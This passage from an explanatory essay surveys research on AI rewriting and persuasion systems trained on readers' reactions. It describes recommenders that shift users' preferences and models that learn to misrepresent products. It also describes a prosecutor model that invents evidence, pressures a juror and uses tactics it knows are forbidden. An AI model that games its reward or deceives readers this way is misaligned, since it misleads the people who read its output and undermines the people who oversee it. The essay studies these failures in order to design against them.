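| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, serving all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender did best when judged by users' current preferences because it had changed those preferences. Judged by the users' original preferences, its choices would have been worth nothing. Serving all three versions of the users mostly solved this but lost some engagement. However, the users were simulated, and the researchers had designed the simulation to reward manipulation. The method also relies on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, which would be hard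 to check with real people.

"Natural" is also hard to define. Random recommendations changed the simulated users too. In the 2023 paper, Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask what happens if people would have become more polarised without the system, and point out that choosing the comparison is a value judgement. For rewriting, a comparison group of people who never see AI text may soon be small and unusual.

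The group might not have to be large. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) studies a similar loop, in which each new language model learns partly from text that earlier models produced, and finds that a relatively small amount of real data keeps the process stable. If a tenth of each training set is real and the rest exactly reflects the previous model, the distance from the real data shrinks by 10% each round. Readers differ from language models, but a small, reliable baseline may likewise be more useful than a large one that drifts.

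### Rewarding only some of the effects

A more ambitious remedy is to reward a rewrite only for effects that come from readers understanding its stated claims. The rewrite would get no credit for changing their trust, attention or reading habits.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, worked out how to do this for AI agents in general. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Their method calculates the reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action, so the agent gains no reward by influencing it.

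In the simplest example, a person is blocking an agent's short path to an ice cream. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects a reward of 10. A path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path. Pushing therefore gains it nothing, so it takes the long way round for a reward of 1. If the person falls in by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short path.

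For rewriting, let $u(R,z)$ measure how well readers match the baseline response when they read $R$ with a level of trust and attention $z$. Ordinary training rewards $u(R,z_R)$, where $z_R$ is the level that the rewrite itself produces. The path-specific objective rewards

$$u(R,z_O),$$

where $z_O$ is the level that the original would have produced. Suppose only 50% of patients would agree to the knee operation if they read the rewritten consent form as critically as they read the original. The rewrite would then score 20 points below a perfect match, although 70% agree in practice.

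Nobody can directly give a patient the words of one form and the trust that comes from another. A tester could tell patients that the form came from a neutral source, or pay them to read carefully, but either method would only approximate that combination. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt explain that experiments alone can't identify the right reward when effects build up over several steps. That requires a simulation or further assumptions about cause and effect. Beliefs are also hard to observe.

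Removing the incentive also doesn't remove the influence. Applying the method to Krueger's recommender simulation slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy. But preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Readers of short newsletters might similarly lose the habit of looking for caveats, even if the system wasn't rewarded for it. The method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm.

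Someone must also decide what counts as delicate. In the same simulation, the researchers protected users' preferences but let the recommender build up their loyalty, reasoning that a good service may fairly earn it. A hospital could make the same argument about patients' trust, which would allow the rewritten consent form again.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues later argued that even judging by people's natural preferences can reward harmful influence. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves the preferences he would naturally have had will push him into it. They compared eight objectives of this kind and found that each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was impractically cautious, often so cautious that the only acceptable choice was to do nothing,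 which for a rewriting system means delivering the original.

A simpler way to handle slow changes is to reward each rewrite only for its own readers' response, so that it gets no credit for making later readers easier to match. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) combine such short-sighted training with an overseer's forecast of whether each step will be useful later. They prove that this removes an agent's incentive to influence its later rewards. However, the agent can still manipulate the overseer, and the method does not prevent tricks that work in a single step, such as compensation and false reassurance in a consent form.

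Optimizing only for immediate reactions can even make manipulation worse. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later. A system that optimizes only for the next click will always choose clickbait, while one that also accounts for later effects has an incentive to avoid it.

### Using the test only as an audit

A company could avoid training on readers' reactions altogether and use the test only to check finished work. The blog post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* has a worked example of why this helps. Suppose 10% of a developer's ideas for training an AI would produce one that does what it should. A test passes 90% of the good AIs and 10% of the bad ones. If the developer tries ideas at random until an AI passes, the odds that it is good are

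$$\frac{10}{90}\times\frac{90}{10}=1,$$

or 50%. If the developer instead trains the AI to pass, and the test is easy to fool, the chance probably stays near 10%, because a bad AI learns to pass as well. The post admits that this second figure is an intuition. The advantage also depends on a decent test and some decent ideas. If only 1% of the ideas are good and good AIs are just twice as likely to pass, an audit raises the chance to about 2%.

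The calculation assumes that the developer takes the first AI that passes. But a company with a rewriting system can easily produce a hundred drafts of a letter and keep the one that scores best. Suppose each draft has a 1% chance of manipulating readers in a way that gives a perfect score, while honest drafts never score quite as well but pass half the time. If the company takes the first draft that passes, the chance that it is manipulative is about 2%. If the company takes the best of a hundred, the chance is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%. Choosing the highest score is a form of optimisation, even though nobody trained the system on the test. A very strict pass mark has a similar effect. If only 1% of honest drafts pass, about half of the passing drafts are manipulative.

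Krueger, Maharaj and Leike found that selecting among learners can reward them for making their later tasks easier, even when none of them is trained to do so. In one test, a learner had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for the second number was a mistake, but it made the first number easier to predict in the next round. Learners that trained only on their current error almost never did this. The researchers then trained learners in groups and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. When the groups were large, the learners often came to make the mistake because it reduced their error in the next round.

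Selection also made users' interests drift faster and further in the recommender simulation. Regularly moving each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that another learner benefited from its influence, largely fixed the problem in the simple tests but did not work well for the recommender.

A company that audits several rewriting systems every few months and keeps the best might therefore select the one that has done most to change its readers. This is less likely if each audit uses new readers and questions, and if the company limits how many drafts or systems it tries. The company can also save a final test for the winning system, but if that system fails and the company picks another, the test has become part of the selection.

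## Experiments that optimised texts against readers' reactions

Several research teams have trained models to write whatever gets the best reaction from readers, which provides some evidence of how these incentives work in practice. The readers were nearly always language models, and people were used only for a final check, if at all.

### Why the readers are models

Training a system on readers' reactions takes more reactions than people can easily supply. By the earlier estimate, checking a rewrite to within 5 points takes about 430 readers per version. Testing four drafts of each of 1,000 leaflets against the originals would therefore take more than two million readings. Training can use less precise scores for each draft, because errors average out over many texts. But the system produces new drafts as it learns, and those need new readings.

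A model reader, a language model whose answers stand in for people's, removes this limit. In each training cycle, the system writes a draft and the model reader outputs a stated belief or a choice. A formula turns that response into a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring drafts more likely.

Errors enter when the model reader responds differently from people. Let $h(T)$ be people's average credence after reading text $T$, $m(T)$ the model reader's credence, and $e(T) = m(T) - h(T)$ the model reader's error. For an original $O$ and a rewrite $R$,

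$$m(R)-m(O)=\big[h(R)-h(O)\big]+\big[e(R)-e(O)\big].$$

A matching target brings the left side to zero, so people end up $e(O)-e(R)$ away from the baseline response. A model reader that is 0.1 too trusting of every text does no harm, because the two errors cancel. Errors that change with the wording do matter, since a rewriting system changes the wording. The problem is worse under a movement target, which rewards wordings that sway the model reader more than they would sway people.

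### How model readers respond to framing

Gain and loss wordings are a good way to look for such errors because both state the same facts. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice on 240 invented decisions, such as whether to accept a treatment or make an investment. They gave each decision four different chances of success and worded each chance both as a gain, such as "80% chance of success", and as a loss, such as "20% chance of not succeeding". The models could answer yes, no or uncertain.

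The model's answer changed with the wording in 32.41% of 6,644 comparisons, but it switched between yes and no in only 0.63% of all comparisons. In the most common change, the model was uncertain after the gain wording and said no after the loss wording. The share of answers that changed ranged from 21.58% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.33% for GPT-4o-mini.

Zhang and colleagues ran a separate test with three of the models and 32 situations, phrased more conversationally, to check whether the effect of gain and loss wording was noise. Asking the same question again changed the answer in 7.12% of comparisons, while switching between gain and loss changed it in 34.20%. They then rewrote the probabilities in a standard form that states both the chance of success and the chance of failure. This cut the changes to 6.68%, about the level of noise. Telling the models to look past the wording only reduced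 them to 22.83%.

The standard form improves a model that gives advice, but it could be a mistake for a model that stands in for human readers, because people react differently to "90% survive" and "10% die". If software puts both into the same form before the model reader sees them, a rewrite that swaps one for the other will always pass. Without the standard form, the swap may fail, but nobody knows whether the model reader reacts as strongly as a patient would. Zhang and colleagues had three people rate the models' answers but did not have people make the same decisions.

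In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models and 198 students four problems they had written to resemble Tversky and Kahneman's. In each problem, 600 people, hectares of forest or other units were at risk, and the safe option saved a third of these for certain. Before choosing, participants could open cards with details such as the cost or the worst case of each option. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording.

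| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The gap was 19 points among students who opened at most one card, with no clear gap among those who opened more. But the students always saw the gain wording first, and on different topics from the loss wording, so the effect of wording can't be separated from the effects of topic and order. Chandramouli and Gernand therefore decline to compare the size of the students' gap with that of the models.

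Even without that comparison, gaps as different as 27 and 79 points mean that several of these models must be poor stand-ins for any given group of people. The models' reactions also depend on the surrounding text. The cards shrank most of the gaps, though this may be partly because most of the added details counted against the gamble, and partly because the prompt had a different format when there were cards. Paraphrasing a problem changed the gap without cards by between 7 and 50 points, depending on the model. A model that responds like people to one sentence may therefore respond quite differently when that sentence is part of a leaflet.

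Using a more rational model as the reader is not an obvious solution. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 comparison by Ge and colleagues in which models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected by gain and loss wording. Such a reader would pass rewrites whose gain or loss wording changes what people choose.

A mismatch between the model reader's reactions and people's, in either direction, can do damage once a system starts to compensate. As an invented example, suppose someone wants an appeal reworded from losses to gains, and the change makes people 20 points more likely to choose the safe option but the model reader 60 points more likely. To bring the model reader back to the baseline, the system makes the gamble sound more attractive. If people respond to that addition as strongly as the model reader does, they end up 40 points less likely to choose the safe option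 than they were at the baseline.

### How beliefs change during a conversation

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tracks how beliefs change during a conversation, whereas framing tests compare single answers. People discussed a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", with a model whose messages opposed their view, and they rated their agreement after each message. The researchers sorted 84 of these conversations into two groups. In one group, people's beliefs barely changed. In the other, they shifted by 0.44 on average on a normalised scale, mostly early on, and then partly reverted.

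Language models told to play the human participant did not reproduce these patterns. Moore and colleagues had another model score how human each conversation seemed, including the beliefs, from 0 to 100. Real people averaged 80.0 and the role-playing models about 64. A third kind of simulated reader, which keeps explicit probabilities for several related beliefs and updates them after each message, averaged 81.3. It uses a language model only to interpret the messages and write the replies. Because a model did the scoring, these results are weaker evidence than a match with people's actual ratings.

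The ranking of persuaders also depended on which simulated reader they faced. One naive persuader moved the role-playing model 0.076 in the intended direction but moved the reader with explicit beliefs 0.069 the other way. A company that compares rewriting systems using a single simulated reader could therefore pick the wrong system.

The equation above suggests that, before training, the tester should give several originals and their rewrites to both people and the model reader, then compare how much people's responses change between versions with how much the model's do. Agreement on the originals alone is not enough. The tester should also repeat the check with rewrites from the trained system, because training favours wordings that the first check may not have included.

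### When a small error changes every choice

Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, worked out how much such errors can matter. In their model, a seller chooses a wording, such as a slogan, which gives the buyer a starting belief about the product. The seller also fixes a rule for releasing evidence, such as which products to discount. The buyer updates the starting belief by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected value. The seller doesn't control which starting belief each slogan produces, so a language model has to estimate it.

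If the seller can change only the wording, a tiny change in belief can make the expected profit jump. As with the used laptop, a shift of 0.02 can change every buyer's decision, so a slogan chosen using a model reader with an error that small can lose every sale. Dütting and colleagues also prove that finding even a nearly optimal belief is NP-hard in this case, so no known method does it quickly for large problems. If the seller can also adjust the rule for releasing evidence, the jumps disappear, roughly because a little more evidence can make up for a belief that falls just short.

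A rewriting system is more fragile because it can change the wording but not the facts. This is a reason to prefer judging rewrites by the reader's beliefs rather than its choices when the reader is a model. An error of 0.02 in an estimated credence is small, but it can reverse a predicted choice.

The researchers also tried the idea on advertising. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 estimated what buyers would believe after seeing a slogan and used feedback to search for better slogans, while ordinary software calculated the best rule for releasing evidence. The paper reports that this produced good slogans. A rewriting system would depend most on the models' estimates of beliefs, but the paper describes its own work on how well they make those estimates as preliminary.

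### Training on a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that would move readers. Each text was based on a source, such as an Amazon product description, a candidate's biography or a news article, so the text can be checked against the facts in that source.

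For each of 1,024 sources per task, the model wrote two drafts. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 different people, who each explained what they thought of the drafts and chose one, giving 20,480 choices per task in a single pass. One training method taught the model to imitate the drafts that won the most votes. The other also taught it to predict the simulated people's comments.

El and Zou then tested the models on new sources. In most cases, the trained model's drafts beat the untrained model's slightly more than half the time. Qwen's social media posts improved most, winning 57.5% of comparisons after training with comments. GPT-4o checked each text for several kinds of harm, and the table shows the percentage of texts in which it found them.

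| Harm | Qwen: untrained | Qwen: votes | Qwen: votes and comments | Llama: untrained | Llama: votes | Llama: votes and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
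| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Nearly all the rates rose, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In another, a post about a bombing put the death toll at 80, though the article said at least 78. A reader-response test would miss both additions unless someone asked readers about the material or the number.

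The results are less consistent than the abstract suggests. Its 6.3% rise in sales and 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing come from different training methods. The 14.0% is also a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more in a thousand. For Qwen's pitches, training on votes raised misrepresentation from 0.91% to 1.43% but hardly improved the win rate. Disinformation fell in Llama's posts but rose to nearly three times the original rate in Qwen's, which is the clearest sign of harm. As a further control, training a model on randomly chosen drafts would show how much of the change comes from the audience's choices and how much from extra training of any kind.

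El and Zou also checked one result with people, who compared sales pitches that Llama wrote before and after training with comments. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), and the simulated audience preferred it in 55.9%. This is encouraging for the use of models as readers, especially since GPT-4o-mini was the model most sensitive to framing in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. However, the comparison only shows that the two audiences preferred the trained model's pitches about equally often. It doesn't show whether the pitches misled them, and people who preferred the pitch for the silicone watch case may have been deceived about the product.

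### A prosecutor that invents evidence

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tested whether a system that has learned to mislead its readers recognises when it is making things up. They used trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence for each case. After each of three exchanges, another model, playing a juror, reported the probability that it would convict. The prosecutor's reward was the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

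With a stubborn juror, who started at 0.1, training increased the average rise from 0.49 to 0.86 for a prosecutor based on Qwen3-4B, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one based on Qwen3-8B. Invented claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutors distorted real evidence more and pressured the juror with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". Invented claims also became more common in two tasks that were not part of the training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

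Misrepresentation and fabrication were among the tactics most strongly associated with conviction, but so were some honest ones, such as logical argument. The reward did not depend on honesty, so training kept both kinds of tactic when they worked.

Wei and colleagues then asked the prosecutors whether invented claims from the trials were true according to the evidence. They tested the same sets of claims on versions of the prosecutor from before, during and after training. The more training a version had, the more often it accepted an invented claim as true. Claims invented late in training were easier to spot, so the growing error came from the prosecutor and not from subtler inventions. The prosecutors also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of a trial than when asked separately. A company should therefore not rely on a rewriting system trained on readers' reactions to check its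 own rewrites.

The researchers tried several remedies:

- Before training, they gave the prosecutor a list of acceptable and unacceptable tactics, which reduced the unacceptable ones by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger. Having it also imitate honest transcripts reduced them by 16% to 45%. But these gains faded once training on the juror's belief began. The prosecutor's written reasoning sometimes showed that it knew a tactic was forbidden, and it used the tactic anyway.
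- Training the prosecutor to recognise invented claims made it nearly perfect at this, but it went on using about as many unacceptable tactics as before.
- Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each kind of unacceptable tactic cut their number by 57% and 55%. The prosecutor became less persuasive, though. For the smaller model, the juror's shift grew by only 27% over training, compared with about 75% without the penalty.
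- The best compromise combined the list, honest transcripts written by GPT-5.4-mini and the penalty. Unacceptable tactics fell by 72% and 61%, and the juror's shift grew by 31% and 49%.

The same model played the juror, decided which tactics to penalise and counted them afterwards. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the prosecutor learning which tactics that model overlooks. The estimate of the improvement would be better if a different model or people counted the tactics.

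This suggests that the reward for rewriting needs to include keeping the meaning. Instructing a model to keep the meaning was already unreliable, and training on readers' reactions seems to make instructions even less reliable.

### Rewarding each step of a change of mind

A model reader doesn't have to state its belief in words. In Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, the training software reads it from the probabilities the model assigns to its next word. After each exchange between a persuader and a simulated person, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation and adds a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person is now more open to the proposal. If $p_t^{\text{yes}}$ and $p_t^{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities of the two answers after exchange $t$, the reading for that question is

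$$s_t = p_t^{\text{yes}} - p_t^{\text{no}} .$$

The software averages the readings for three questions to get $B_t$, and gives the persuader a reward of $(B_t - B_{t-1})/2$. Over a conversation these rewards add up to half the difference between the last average and the first, so the persuader gains nothing by lowering the average and then raising it again. A separate reward depends on whether the simulated person accepts in the end.

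The persuader trained on 1,800 situations twice, with four conversations per situation each time, for a total of 14,400 conversations of up to six exchanges. Simulated people fully accepted its proposal in 63 of 120 new situations (52.5%), compared with 43 (35.8%) for the best version trained without these step-by-step rewards and 31 (25.8%) for the best ordinary model. Liu and colleagues also report that the trained persuader could handle simulated people played by models not used in its training.

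The same readings could be used to reward a system for rewrites that match the original's effect on the model reader. The software would ask the model reader the same question after each text and give a higher reward for a smaller difference between the readings. This avoids the random variation in written answers and takes little compute, because the model reader produces only one word. However, the precision applies only to the model reader, not to people.

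The other two questions are whether the persuader has understood the person's worries and whether it is being persuasive. None of the three is about whether the persuader's claims are true or whether the person feels under pressure, so a misleading answer that reassures the person could raise all three readings.

The experiments by El and Zou, Wei and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all used movement targets, and the seller in Dütting and colleagues' model also tries to move the buyer, so they are only indirect evidence about matching targets. PICO and CoACT used matching targets, but for compressed images and for the printouts that a coding agent reads. With a matching target, the prosecutor would gain nothing by pushing the juror beyond the belief that the full evidence produces. It might still invent a claim to replace real evidence it had left out, since that would restore the baseline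 response. It is not yet known whether training leads a system to do this.

### Choosing among faithful rewrites

The system in *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (Wen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) rewrites fact-checkers' explanations to suit different readers and uses a separate check to protect the content. One reader might want the verdict first, while another might want the evidence first or plainer language.

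To produce training examples, a model writes four versions of an explanation in different styles. A separate language-model check, called the fidelity auditor, tests whether each version preserves the verdict, makes only claims that the evidence supports, and avoids overstating that evidence. If any version still fails after two rounds of revision, the system discards the whole set. If all four pass, a simulated reader with a particular background sees them in four different orders and picks a favourite each time. The choice counts only if the reader picks the same version at least three times and also prefers it to the original.

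People tend to prefer good writing whatever their background, and so do simulated readers. The system therefore also looks for pairs of explanations on which two simulated readers have opposite preferences. The rewriter learns from these pairs what suits each reader. Later in training, the rewriter produces new drafts, the auditor removes the unfaithful ones, and simulated readers rank the rest. Wen and colleagues report that their small rewriter's explanations suited the simulated readers better than those of much larger general models, while staying highly faithful to the facts.

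Because the auditor is separate here, a version that fails the audit is rejected, however much readers would have liked it. This is a clear advantage over adding everything into one score, as the Google system for simplifying texts did. In that system, one extra point of readability could outweigh two untrue additions.

The auditor's listed checks, though, mainly cover what a version says, not what it leaves out. One of the four styles is designed to give only the shortest sufficient support for the verdict. An explanation could therefore omit a weaker piece of contrary evidence and still pass, unless the auditor treated the omission as overstating the case.

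Choosing the draft that readers prefer also magnifies the auditor's mistakes, much as picking the best of a hundred drafts of a letter favoured the manipulative ones. If readers like exaggeration, an exaggerated draft that the auditor misses is likely to win. The simulated readers report only which explanation suits them, so the test doesn't show whether they are as sure of the verdict as readers of the original would be. Also asking how sure they are would combine a fidelity check with the belief version.

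### Matching what people perceive

It is unclear whether anyone has trained a text rewriter on a matching target with human readers. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) may come closest. It trained models on people's reactions and used those models to choose between drafts.

In their main study, 1,501 people in Britain wrote paragraphs about political proposals, and a model wrote a paragraph for each, working from the person's own paragraph, bullet points or only a rating of agreement. The writers could edit the model's paragraphs but did so only 23% of the time. Then 10,017 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI-assisted paragraphs made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. Across 20 such scales, the average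 difference was about 10 points when the model worked from bullet points, and still 4.8 points when it only had to rewrite the full paragraph.

Röttger and colleagues then tried to stop the models from making people seem more extreme. They used the ratings from the main study to train two predictors. One predicts how readers will perceive the position in an AI-written paragraph $y$, which can be called $f(y)$. The other, $g(b)$, predicts from the writer's bullet points $b$ how readers would perceive the position in the writer's own paragraph. The model writes several drafts, and the system picks the one with the smallest predicted gap,

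$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y |f(y)-g(b)| .$$

This is a matching target, because the system aims for the impression that the person's own words would have made. Unlike the model readers in the persuasion studies, the predictors were trained on people's ratings of this kind of text. But the system only chooses between drafts and doesn't retrain the model that writes them. The model also wrote from bullet points, so the task was closer to drafting than to rewriting.

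The team tested the result with 769 new writers and 2,543 readers. Without any correction, AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. A 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position reduced this to 6.2, a drop that could be due to chance. Choosing drafts with the two predictors reduced it to 3.4. Aiming to match the baseline can therefore bring readers' actual responses closer to it, even when the system relies on predicted responses. But almost half of the distortion remained, which is more than a tolerance of 2 points would allow.

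Choosing drafts to match readers' judgements of the writer's position also changed their other impressions of the writer. The chosen drafts made writers seem less confident, clear and knowledgeable than the uncorrected AI paragraphs did, but still more so than the writers' own text did. Seeming less confident is welcome if the aim is to keep the writer's actual degree of confidence, but losing clarity is a problem when someone requested the rewrite to make the text clearer. The system could not distinguish the wanted change from the unwanted one because its target covered only the writer's position.

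Replacing the predictors with people's answers would avoid prediction errors, but the questions would have to be hard enough to separate good drafts from bad ones. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) reports a small test in which four people read 20 paragraphs, each in one of two versions that GPT-6 Astra had written from different prompts. They answered every comprehension question correctly, whichever version they read. A system rewarded for such answers would get the same score for every draft and learn nothing.

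The correction protected writers' words, but they liked the result less. They preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 58.9% of cases without the correction and 48.8% with it. In the main study, most writers had said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. A company that judges its writing assistant by how often customers accept the text would still have a reason to leave the correction out.
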